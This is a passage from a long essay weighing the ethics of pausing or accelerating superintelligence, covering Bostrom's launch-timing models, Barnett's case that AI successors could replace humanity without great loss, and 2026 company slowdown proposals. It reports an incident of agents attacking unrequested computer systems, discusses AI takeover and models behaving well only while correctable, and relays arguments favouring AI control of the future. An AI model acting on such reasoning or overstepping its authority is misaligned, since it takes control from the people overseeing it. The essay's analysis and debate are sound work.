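The argument can also seem to prove too much. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes Bostrom's advice as meant for "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians". A risk-neutral person treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives as equal to saving one life for certain. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster could support about 10³⁰ biological human lives over a billion years. A policy that killed a million people and cut extinction risk by one in a trillion would then save 10¹⁸ lives on average. Most people would find that policy monstrous and might reasonably distrust any argument for it.

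One reply is that ignoring small probabilities also causes problems. A thousand measures that each reduce extinction risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would together reduce it by about one percentage point, but a rule of ignoring such small effects would reject them all.

A better reply, at least for AI, is that the probabilities may not be tiny. Suppose a pause would lead to 100 million deaths, and the whole future is worth only a hundred times as much as the lives of the 8 billion people now alive. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would then be worth 8 billion lives, or 80 times the number lost. This result doesn't depend on assuming that people will settle other galaxies. But if the pause cut the risk by only one in a million, the benefit would be worth 800,000 lives, and supporters would have to value the future far more highly to justify the deaths. So the objection,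 though strong against the claim that any reduction in risk justifies a pause, is weak against a pause that would cut the risk by several percentage points.

Some people would object regardless of how the totals came out. Ord acknowledges that his framework leaves out parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. A dying patient might say that governments have no right to withhold a cure for the sake of people who don't yet exist. Others could say that AI companies have no right to expose them to a risk of extinction.

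### The same question for people now alive

In the last part of the 2003 paper, Bostrom asks what would follow if only existing people counted. If none of them would live to benefit from space settlement, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some 6 billion lives. He considers this a very large disaster but roughly comparable in scale to poverty and disease, so preventing it would no longer take priority over everything else.

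He then argued that nobody should be too confident that existing people will miss the benefits. Even with a 1 per cent chance that medicine would halt ageing in time, some of them might live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. They would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance these two dangers, and Bostrom thought this should lead them to put more emphasis on speed. His 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence pursues that question and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, which he says he may never do.

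## The case for early superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of better health. Without it, the risk of death on any given day is small, but the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Waiting a while may make sense if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. Some writers instead compare building superintelligence to making all of humanity play Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because people who refuse to play can expect to go on living, whereas everyone alive today will die of something even if nobody builds superintelligence.

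His 2026 paper on timing turns this comparison into a series of models, starting with a very simple one.

### Launch now or never

In the first model, the only options are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

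Suppose launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Life expectancy after a launch is then (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which exceeds the 40 years expected without a launch as long as *x* is below about 97 per cent. If life afterwards were also twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to each life, the limit falls to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life is also twice as good.

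Bostrom has said that he picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is very risky. He considers the figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But it is an average, and some commenters on the paper doubt that everyone would get the treatment. If one person in a hundred got it and the rest still had 40 years to live, the average would be only about 54 years, and the tolerable risk would fall to 25 per cent. The test also treats death as the worst outcome. A commenter objects that whoever controlled a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

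The 97 per cent limit applies to extinction, not misalignment. Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be as high as 100 per cent, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive. In this calculation, even a takeover that left people powerless would count as a success if they lived long enough, whatever it did to humanity's potential.

### How long to wait

A patient can postpone an operation, and AI developers can postpone a launch while safety research continues. In the next model, people die at a constant rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and declines exponentially at rate r. After t years, it is p₀e^(−rt). A person's expected remaining years are then:

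E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best wait:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

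Suppose safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, which makes r about 0.105. Bostrom's formula then implies that launching becomes optimal once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or about 18.6 per cent. Reaching that level takes about eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and about 9.4 years if it starts at 50 per cent.

The threshold is so high because people may die while they wait. At a risk of 20 per cent, a year's research lowers the chance of extinction by about two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year and missing an 80 per cent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of two points. At a risk of 50 per cent, a year's research lowers the chance of extinction by five points, while waiting lowers each person's chance of a very long life by only about 1.25 points.

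If the risk starts at 95 per cent, the best wait grows from two years when research cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year to 15.5 years at 10 per cent a year and about 31 years at 1 per cent. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for the last case, which a reader identified as a misprint.) But with no safety progress at all, waiting gains nothing, so it is best to launch at once despite the 95 per cent risk.

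Even on these assumptions, existing people can also lose little from a pause several years longer than the optimum. In the 20 per cent case, the best wait is eight months, which adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120. Waiting five years instead would reduce life expectancy by only about 2 per cent from its maximum, and would lower the risk of extinction from 18.6 to about 12 per cent. Waiting matters more in the 50 per cent case, where a delay of 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

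The formula also exaggerates the danger of waiting. At a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent, about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent. Most people now alive will die decades from now, but the formula's constant rate places many of those deaths in the next few years. Using 0.8 per cent instead lengthens the best wait from eight months to about 11 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and from 9.4 years to almost 20 if it starts at 50 per cent. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, this correction changes the results in these cases more than any of the refinements he adds later.

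### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom next adds three features of people's preferences. The table shows how they change the best length of time to wait when safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 8 months | 9.4 years |
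| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risking what they have | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes people more cautious at first, because most of the gain from superintelligence lies centuries away. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 more years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, while an ordinary remaining lifespan is worth about 18. The tolerable risk in the go/no-go test therefore falls from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. Anyone who cares less about their own distant future should find 97 per cent far too high.

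If life would be much better after the launch, impatience shortens the best wait, because people want the improvement sooner. With life twice as good and a starting risk of 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent cuts the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7. But with a 3 per cent discount rate and risk falling by 10 per cent a year, waiting is best while the risk is above 34 per cent, however good life might become.

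To model risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that each extra year of good life adds less value than the one before. He uses the function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where x is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of life and γ measures how quickly extra years lose value. His main estimate of γ, 0.26, comes from health economics. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Someone with γ = 0.26 would also refuse. Ignoring discounting, they would accept if winning gave them about two and a half times their remaining lifespan. Many people would surely refuse even that, and for them the best wait would be longer.

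### The old, the young and the worst off

An average also hides conflicts between older and younger people. By Bostrom's formula, with risk falling by 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch once the risk is down to 48 per cent, while someone who expects another 60 should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is about four months for the older person and nearly 13 years for the younger.

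The real gap is probably wider. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Waiting a few years would hardly affect their chance of living to see the launch, though they could lose some years of a better life. The same wait might deprive a terminally ill person of their only chance of survival.

Bostrom argues that people who are sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Policymakers who give extra weight to the worse off (a view called prioritarianism) should therefore accept a shorter wait. He finds that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations.

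Whether this argument favours the old depends on what makes someone badly off. The old have the stronger claim if being badly off means having few years left, but the young do if it means having lived few years so far. Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment, of which there is only one dose, and finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the better claim.

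If instead about 70 years make a full life and more years add little, the best wait would be much longer, because an early launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan while offering the old almost nothing. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

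### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom then separates the time before a system is ready from any pause between that point and full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of such a pause, because researchers could study the real system instead of weaker predecessors. They could run it under tight restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Later progress would be slower, because they would have already solved the easier problems.

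| Stage of the pause | Length | Fall in risk, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 years | 70% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Fourth | Unlimited | 2% |

At these rates, the first 1.3 years cut the risk nearly in half, while the next five cut it by only 23 to 41 per cent, so the best pause is often 1.3 years. If the system already exists, the best pause is 1.3 years at an initial risk of 20 per cent and 6.3 years at 80 per cent.

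When developers can also choose how quickly to build the system, it is often best to hurry. Bostrom sums up the approach of building quickly and then pausing before launch as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally be ready in 10 years, the risk from launching today would be 50 per cent, and research before the system exists cuts this risk by 5 per cent a year. If researchers could have the system immediately, existing people would do best to get it now and pause for 1.3 years before launch.

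Calculated from his rates, the risk at launch in that example would be about 26 per cent. If developers took the usual 10 years and then made the same pause, the risk would be about 16 per cent. Hurrying would therefore add 10 percentage points of extinction risk to bring the launch forward by 10 years. On an impersonal view this is a very bad trade, because the astronomical waste argument implies that a ten-year delay loses almost nothing.

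Someone who cares only about existing people also has reasons to doubt the plan. Bostrom assumes the rates and gives no data for them. The plan requires that researchers can safely study a superintelligence before deploying it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such a system might already be too dangerous to contain, in which case the pause would come too late. And whoever had the system would need to stop when they were most tempted to launch it, which would be hard with a rival a few months behind.

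In another of Bostrom's models, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is, and its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. They test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its risk at that moment. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and later after failures. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. Even with the best policy, the average risk at launch ranges from 4 to 21 per cent across the eight scenarios, because researchers can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one when the system passes a test.

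Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He sets aside the impersonal view and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could go wrong in many ways.

### Preferences and consent

These disclaimers don't satisfy the mathematician Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead!* calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He worries that readers will take Bostrom's paper as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can tell any critic that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone.

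Häggström also argues that the models leave out most of what people want. If people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 per cent. Bostrom does not discuss consent either. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

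The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of the paper, saying that the surgery analogy leaves a utilitarian planner to decide for the patient. Bostrom replied that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision, whoever ought to make it. He added that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or endorse it all things considered, but he thinks its implications are worth knowing because it might be part of a more plausible view. He also conceded that people may well quote the paper in misleading ways.

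That is a reasonable defence of studying the view, but it doesn't answer the point about consent. A patient may accept a dangerous operation that most people would refuse. With superintelligence, people who would refuse the risk have to face it too.

### Killing 97 per cent to benefit 3 per cent

A reader of the paper pointed out that Bostrom also uses "doom" in a broader sense, to mean the expected share of people who die. In that sense, a policy certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would do as well in the go/no-go test as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first policy monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the second is worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild.

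Bostrom answered that the test shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable, and that his later models include other considerations. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but its results would be extremely unequal, which matters to some egalitarians.

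The distinction between killing and allowing progress is weaker than it looks, because launching a system that will probably kill everyone is also an act. The reader added that the timing models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in these models is when the risk is still 32 per cent, although waiting a few more decades would bring it close to zero. By the same reasoning, launching then is no better than a policy certain to kill about a third of humanity.

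### Children and the survival of humanity

Kulveit also pointed out that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom agreed. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for humanity to survive belonged in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside.

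Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, found that separation hard to accept. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to live a happy life. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on current citizens than on future generations, and even leave future generations with debt. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked directly didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

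This evidence suggests that people give future generations less weight than themselves. But as Habryka said, that is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Even modest concern for the future changes the results substantially. Another reader reran Bostrom's timing model, assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the optimal wait before launch grew from eight months to 11 years. Existing people could still expect about 1,000 more years each, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 18.6 per cent.

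### Longer lives without superintelligence

Everything so far assumes that superintelligence is the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, or even the expectation of one, would justify a much longer wait. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years with less risk of death than they now face in 10.

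He also models a case in which death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as a superintelligent system is ready. If the system exists now and its initial risk is 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at his usual discount rate of 3 per cent. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, the best pause is about 15 years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is, although he models safety progress in detail and admits that longer lives could change his conclusions. Bostrom gave no probability in his reply. He said progress on longevity has been slow so far, but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause as late as possible. He was more hopeful about the science of cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in case future medicine can revive them. He thinks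 there is a decent chance that existing methods already work well enough, but almost nobody uses them.

His argument for pausing late assumes that a pause would slow medical AI along with other AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow AI research on drug discovery and other narrow applications to continue. If that research led to effective treatments for ageing, people now alive could wait much longer for superintelligence.

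## The case that AI successors would carry value forward

Bostrom makes his case for speed by leaving later generations out of the calculation. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-founded the job-automation company Mechanize, argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) and a later essay that counting them supports a pause much less than people suppose, because they might be AIs.

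### Replacement instead of an empty universe

Barnett's argument has six steps:

1. The astronomical waste argument gives extinction its enormous weight because an event such as an asteroid strike would leave nobody to build a valuable future.
2. AIs able to displace humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, perhaps across many galaxies.
3. From an impartial standpoint, lives in that civilisation count as much as human lives, provided AIs are the kind of beings whose welfare matters.
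4. Nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would be worth much less than a human one.
5. The waste argument therefore doesn't justify delaying AI. A takeover would replace one civilisation with another, and its clearest victims would be the people alive at the time.
6. Those people would also gain from early AI, through better medicine and greater wealth, so delay is probably bad for them unless the risk is high.

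Barnett thinks human extinction would be unacceptable. He calls it a devastating loss of eight billion lives, but not a loss on a cosmic scale. He compares it to ordinary generational turnover, in which everyone now alive dies and strangers with partly different values take over. He also accepts that a utilitarian could favour delay, for instance by arguing that AI successors would be unconscious or suffer terribly. But he complains that supporters of delay rarely argue for such premises, so he suspects that they value the human species for its own sake.

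If an AI civilisation were worth 90 per cent as much as a human one, a takeover would still lose a tenth of the long-term future's value. By Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach, cutting the chance of takeover by one percentage point would then justify about five million years of delay. The fourth step of Barnett's argument therefore works only if AI successors would be worth at least as much as humans on average or if, as he argues, their value is so uncertain that nobody can tell which civilisation would be better.

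For the last step, Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones. In this model, if each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, they should accept even a one-in-three chance of extinction for the growth AI might bring. If the benefit of extra income levels off quickly, they should accept only a much smaller risk, unless AI also lengthens their lives. Barnett concludes that delay probably harms existing people when the risk of extinction is below about one in three.

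That limit, like Bostrom's go/no-go test, suits a choice between building AI and never building it, not one about how long to wait. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but doubts it would.

### What the successors would have to be like

Whether an AI civilisation would be as good as a human one depends on whether the AIs would be conscious, whether their preferences would be satisfied, whether their goals would create anything valuable by human standards, and whether it matters which species benefits.

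Barnett thinks sophisticated AIs would probably be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a system processes information, which a computer might reproduce. But the octopus is weaker evidence for conscious AI than it first appears, because octopuses and humans both evolved nervous systems to keep a body alive. Nobody knows whether training a model can also produce consciousness.

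On some versions of utilitarianism, an AI's preferences count even if it isn't conscious. Barnett points out that people who fear a takeover already assume that AIs will have goals. But a system can steer towards an outcome without having any welfare of its own. And even if AIs took control, most of them might not have their preferences satisfied. The systems in charge might run billions of others as workers and ignore their preferences, much as humans ignore those of farm animals.

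The standard example of a misaligned AI is one that wants only to make paperclips. Barnett replies that conscious paperclip-makers might enjoy their work, and he sees little moral difference between wanting a paperclip and wanting a luxury watch. He also expects AIs trained on human writing to absorb many human ideas about what is valuable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, is less hopeful and finds it just as realistic to imagine an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe as successors making their own strange kind of art.

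In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls favouring human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial view. He would be happy to give AIs some control of the future, as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. But someone can want a future with friendship and curiosity in it without caring which species has them. That person would welcome aliens who had both and reject a human tyranny without them. Many people who worry about AI would also be content with a future of digital copies of human minds, which have no genes. Barnett answers that this only widens the category of "human". That may be true of some of these people, but not of anyone who would welcome the aliens.

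Under the forgone-potential definition, these distinctions determine whether a takeover is a catastrophe. The table assumes that the AI civilisation would be as large as a human one and last as long.

| What the AI civilisation is like | If happy experiences matter | If satisfied preferences matter, conscious or not | If what matters is what humans would value on reflection | If only human lives matter |
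|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious AIs achieve pointless goals | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Unconscious AIs create happy, non-human beings and care for them | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Probably no catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Conscious AIs enjoy making paperclips | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Conscious AIs suffer and rarely get what they want | Worse than an empty universe | Worse than an empty universe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
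| Conscious AIs enjoy friendship, art and discovery | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |

"No catastrophe" here means only that the long-term future keeps most of its value. Killing eight billion people to reach that future would still be an atrocity. Under the extinction definition, as most people understand it, these differences between AIs don't matter.

### Would misaligned goals produce much of value?

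Barnett's critics argue that most of the value in a vast future would come from deliberate efforts to create it. Computers running the best lives anyone could design might hold far more value than the same computers running a factory whose workers happened to be content. One critic suggests that even two civilisations that tried to create good experiences could differ a hundredfold in value if they disagreed about which experiences were good. If so, an enormous misaligned civilisation of conscious, satisfied beings could still achieve almost none of the value that was possible.

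Another critic illustrates the point with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold a thousand of them, including yours. AIs aligned with humanity as a whole would give your values a weight of one in a thousand, while AIs with randomly drawn values would give them an average weight of one in a million. Anyone who cares about a particular set of values should therefore prefer to keep the existing mixture.

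Barnett replies that AIs would not have to do much to match humans. Few humans are total utilitarians, and people create conscious creatures mostly for other purposes, such as meat. He expects aligned AIs mainly to increase consumption by people alive at the time. Creating good experiences is also a fairly simple goal, so other conscious minds might arrive at it as often as humans do. Human values aren't stable either, since utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago.

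His critics answer that a minority could be enough. If a tenth of the world's wealth belonged to people who wanted to create good lives on a vast scale, and everyone else wanted land on Earth or the prettiest stars, the minority could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. They add that humans probably became utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, which AIs may not feel.

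The critics have the better argument here, though it doesn't show that a misaligned future would be worth almost nothing. AIs trained on human writing wouldn't get their values at random, so the thousandfold gap in the toy model is much too large. But by the waste argument, even a 10 per cent loss of value would justify a long delay on an impersonal view.

### Is acceleration an equally good default?

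Barnett's main defence is that nobody knows whether AIs would have better or worse values than humans. If AIs' values would be better, delay might entrench the worse human ones. He therefore considers acceleration as reasonable a default as delay. He also rejects acting on a slight imbalance, such as a 51 per cent chance that delay is better, because each new argument could reverse the policy. He thinks it is wiser to rely on the effects that people can judge with some confidence, namely those on people now alive.

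But even if we don't know which civilisation would be better, one of the two mistakes is worse. If misaligned AIs take control, humans can't reverse it, whereas humans who keep control can still create AI successors later if they conclude that those would be better. Taking a thousand years to decide would put only about one in five million reachable galaxies out of reach. From an impartial standpoint, that is a strong reason to wait even if AIs are as likely to do better as to do worse.

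One of Barnett's two answers is that keeping the choice open is valuable only if humanity would choose well, and he sees no reason to favor human values in this way. This reduces the value of keeping the choice open but doesn't eliminate it, unless humans would never hand over control even when they should. Misaligned AIs might also reflect on their values, but nobody would have chosen them for their willingness to do so.

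Barnett's other answer is that waiting isn't neutral, because the present generation would die and another would replace it. That is a serious loss for the living, but it does little to support his claim about the impartial view, on which a generation's delay hardly matters. A better objection is that humanity would also lose the choice if a pause never ended. Barnett takes that danger seriously, and he also worries about the surveillance and coercion needed to enforce a halt.

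### The claims of the people replaced

A government that killed its citizens to make room for happier ones would wrong them, however happy the newcomers were. Critics say an AI takeover would be wrong for the same reason, and one of them likens excusing it because the successors would be better to defending genocide. Barnett agrees that a takeover would be dreadful for its victims, but argues that supporters of a pause are also willing to sacrifice living people. Some have told him that a pause could be worthwhile even if billions of people died earlier than they would have with AI's help. But failing to hasten a cure isn't quite the same as exposing everyone to a lethal system without their consent.

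AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, applies the objection to total utilitarianism in general. If AIs could turn resources into pleasure much more efficiently than humans, the theory would favour giving everything to the AIs. The commentary warns that people with such views could endanger humanity from inside AI companies. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally superior. This is only one person's estimate, and the commentary's details about who married or lived with whom are poor evidence of what anyone would do. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names endorse extinction.

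As an alternative, AI Frontiers recommends caring about others in proportion to how closely they are connected to us. This would protect humans from replacement, but it could also justify neglecting people in distant countries.

The philosophers Carl Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which AIs with a great capacity for happiness receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. The commentary also criticises this arrangement, objecting that humans would "get to live in a terrarium". But the compromise shows that even someone who gives AIs enormous moral weight has almost no reason to sacrifice humanity, because leaving humans a comfortable share of the universe would barely reduce what the AIs receive. The argument for AI successors supports creating them without requiring that they seize power.

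Barnett would prefer to give AIs legal rights and a peaceful place in society, with constraints on any human or AI that threatened violence. Bradley and Saad (2025) likewise argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

### What evidence could settle

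Researchers can study whether a model's preferences stay stable across situations, and whether it is built as particular theories of consciousness require. AI Frontiers reports emerging evidence that some models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but says there is no conclusive proof. Such behaviour is hard to interpret because the models learned from many human descriptions of both.

In an interview with Qureshi and Wiblin recorded in December 2025, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. If he is right, establishing whether an AI is conscious might not settle its moral status. Mogensen also takes seriously arguments that human extinction could be morally desirable, but he concludes that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

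Evidence about values is easier to collect, but it may not apply to an AI that takes over. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that today's AIs live up to human moral standards better than humans do, partly because developers reward good behaviour far more often than evolution or upbringing does. It adds that training might unintentionally reward selfishness in superhuman systems. More importantly, an AI that seized power wouldn't be typical, so good behaviour by systems that haven't tried to seize power is a poor guide to its values. An AI might also behave well only while humans could still correct it.

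No experiment can show whether species matters morally, or whether satisfied preferences have value without consciousness. For the questions that research can address, one of Barnett's critics argued that the lack of evidence is a reason to delay until researchers have studied them. Barnett replied that a delay would mainly make AIs serve human interests, which isn't the same as making the future better from an impartial view. A pause would help answer his challenge only if researchers also used it to study what AIs value and whether their lives can go well or badly.

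## The case for a short, conditional slowdown

People who want to slow AI down without stopping it also treat what researchers would do with extra time as the central question. They want superintelligence, or at least much more capable AI, and they think developers can make it safe enough if safety work keeps up. So they favour short delays and rules that let a company proceed once it has shown that its safeguards work. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, adopted versions of this position.

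### From an open letter to company policy

The idea of a short pause became widely known in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules during the pause, but none of the leading labs stopped.

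In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any serious degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He may be right about alignment research, but the letter also asked for audits and regulation, and governments could have started on those without a dangerous model to study.

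By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for at least the option of a pause. Anthropic called for one in June, though it pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. A critical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept". Also in June, Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, urged the US government to require testing for dangers such as loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026).

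In his essay of 12 September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the internet.

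He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that if this delayed critical levels of capability by "even an extra year or two" and researchers used the time well, it could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four priorities for that time: better day-to-day security and monitoring, alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and tests that a model can't evade.

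The argument resembles Bostrom's case for building quickly and pausing late, since both depend on researchers learning most from systems close to the dangerous ones. Waiting a year or two is plausible even on a person-affecting view, since it falls within the range Bostrom's formula gives for a starting risk of 20 per cent. But Amodei does not estimate the present risk or how fast research would reduce it, so "greatly" could mean a fall from 20 per cent to 5 or from 2 per cent to 1.

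### Anthropic's delay and the law it wants

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei describes several steps Anthropic has taken on its own and proposes that Congress impose stricter ones on every frontier company.

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its general abilities from large amounts of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei, the company's CEO, said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January.

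Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work, and capability research can continue with older models. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a process that might otherwise feed on itself.

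He wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. However quickly companies learned to train models, a 60-day wait would limit them to about six generations a year in which each helps build the next. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The rule would have little effect while each generation takes many months, but a much larger one if AI research sped up enough to produce a new generation every few weeks.

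The waiting period is one of five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation. The others, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them, are:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
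- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but Diario TI notes that he doesn't propose specific thresholds and leaves an agency to set them. It is also unclear how much better a model must be before the 60-day wait applies. A company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. Safety work is exempt, but it is often hard to separate from work on capabilities, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

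### OpenAI's limit on superiority to humans

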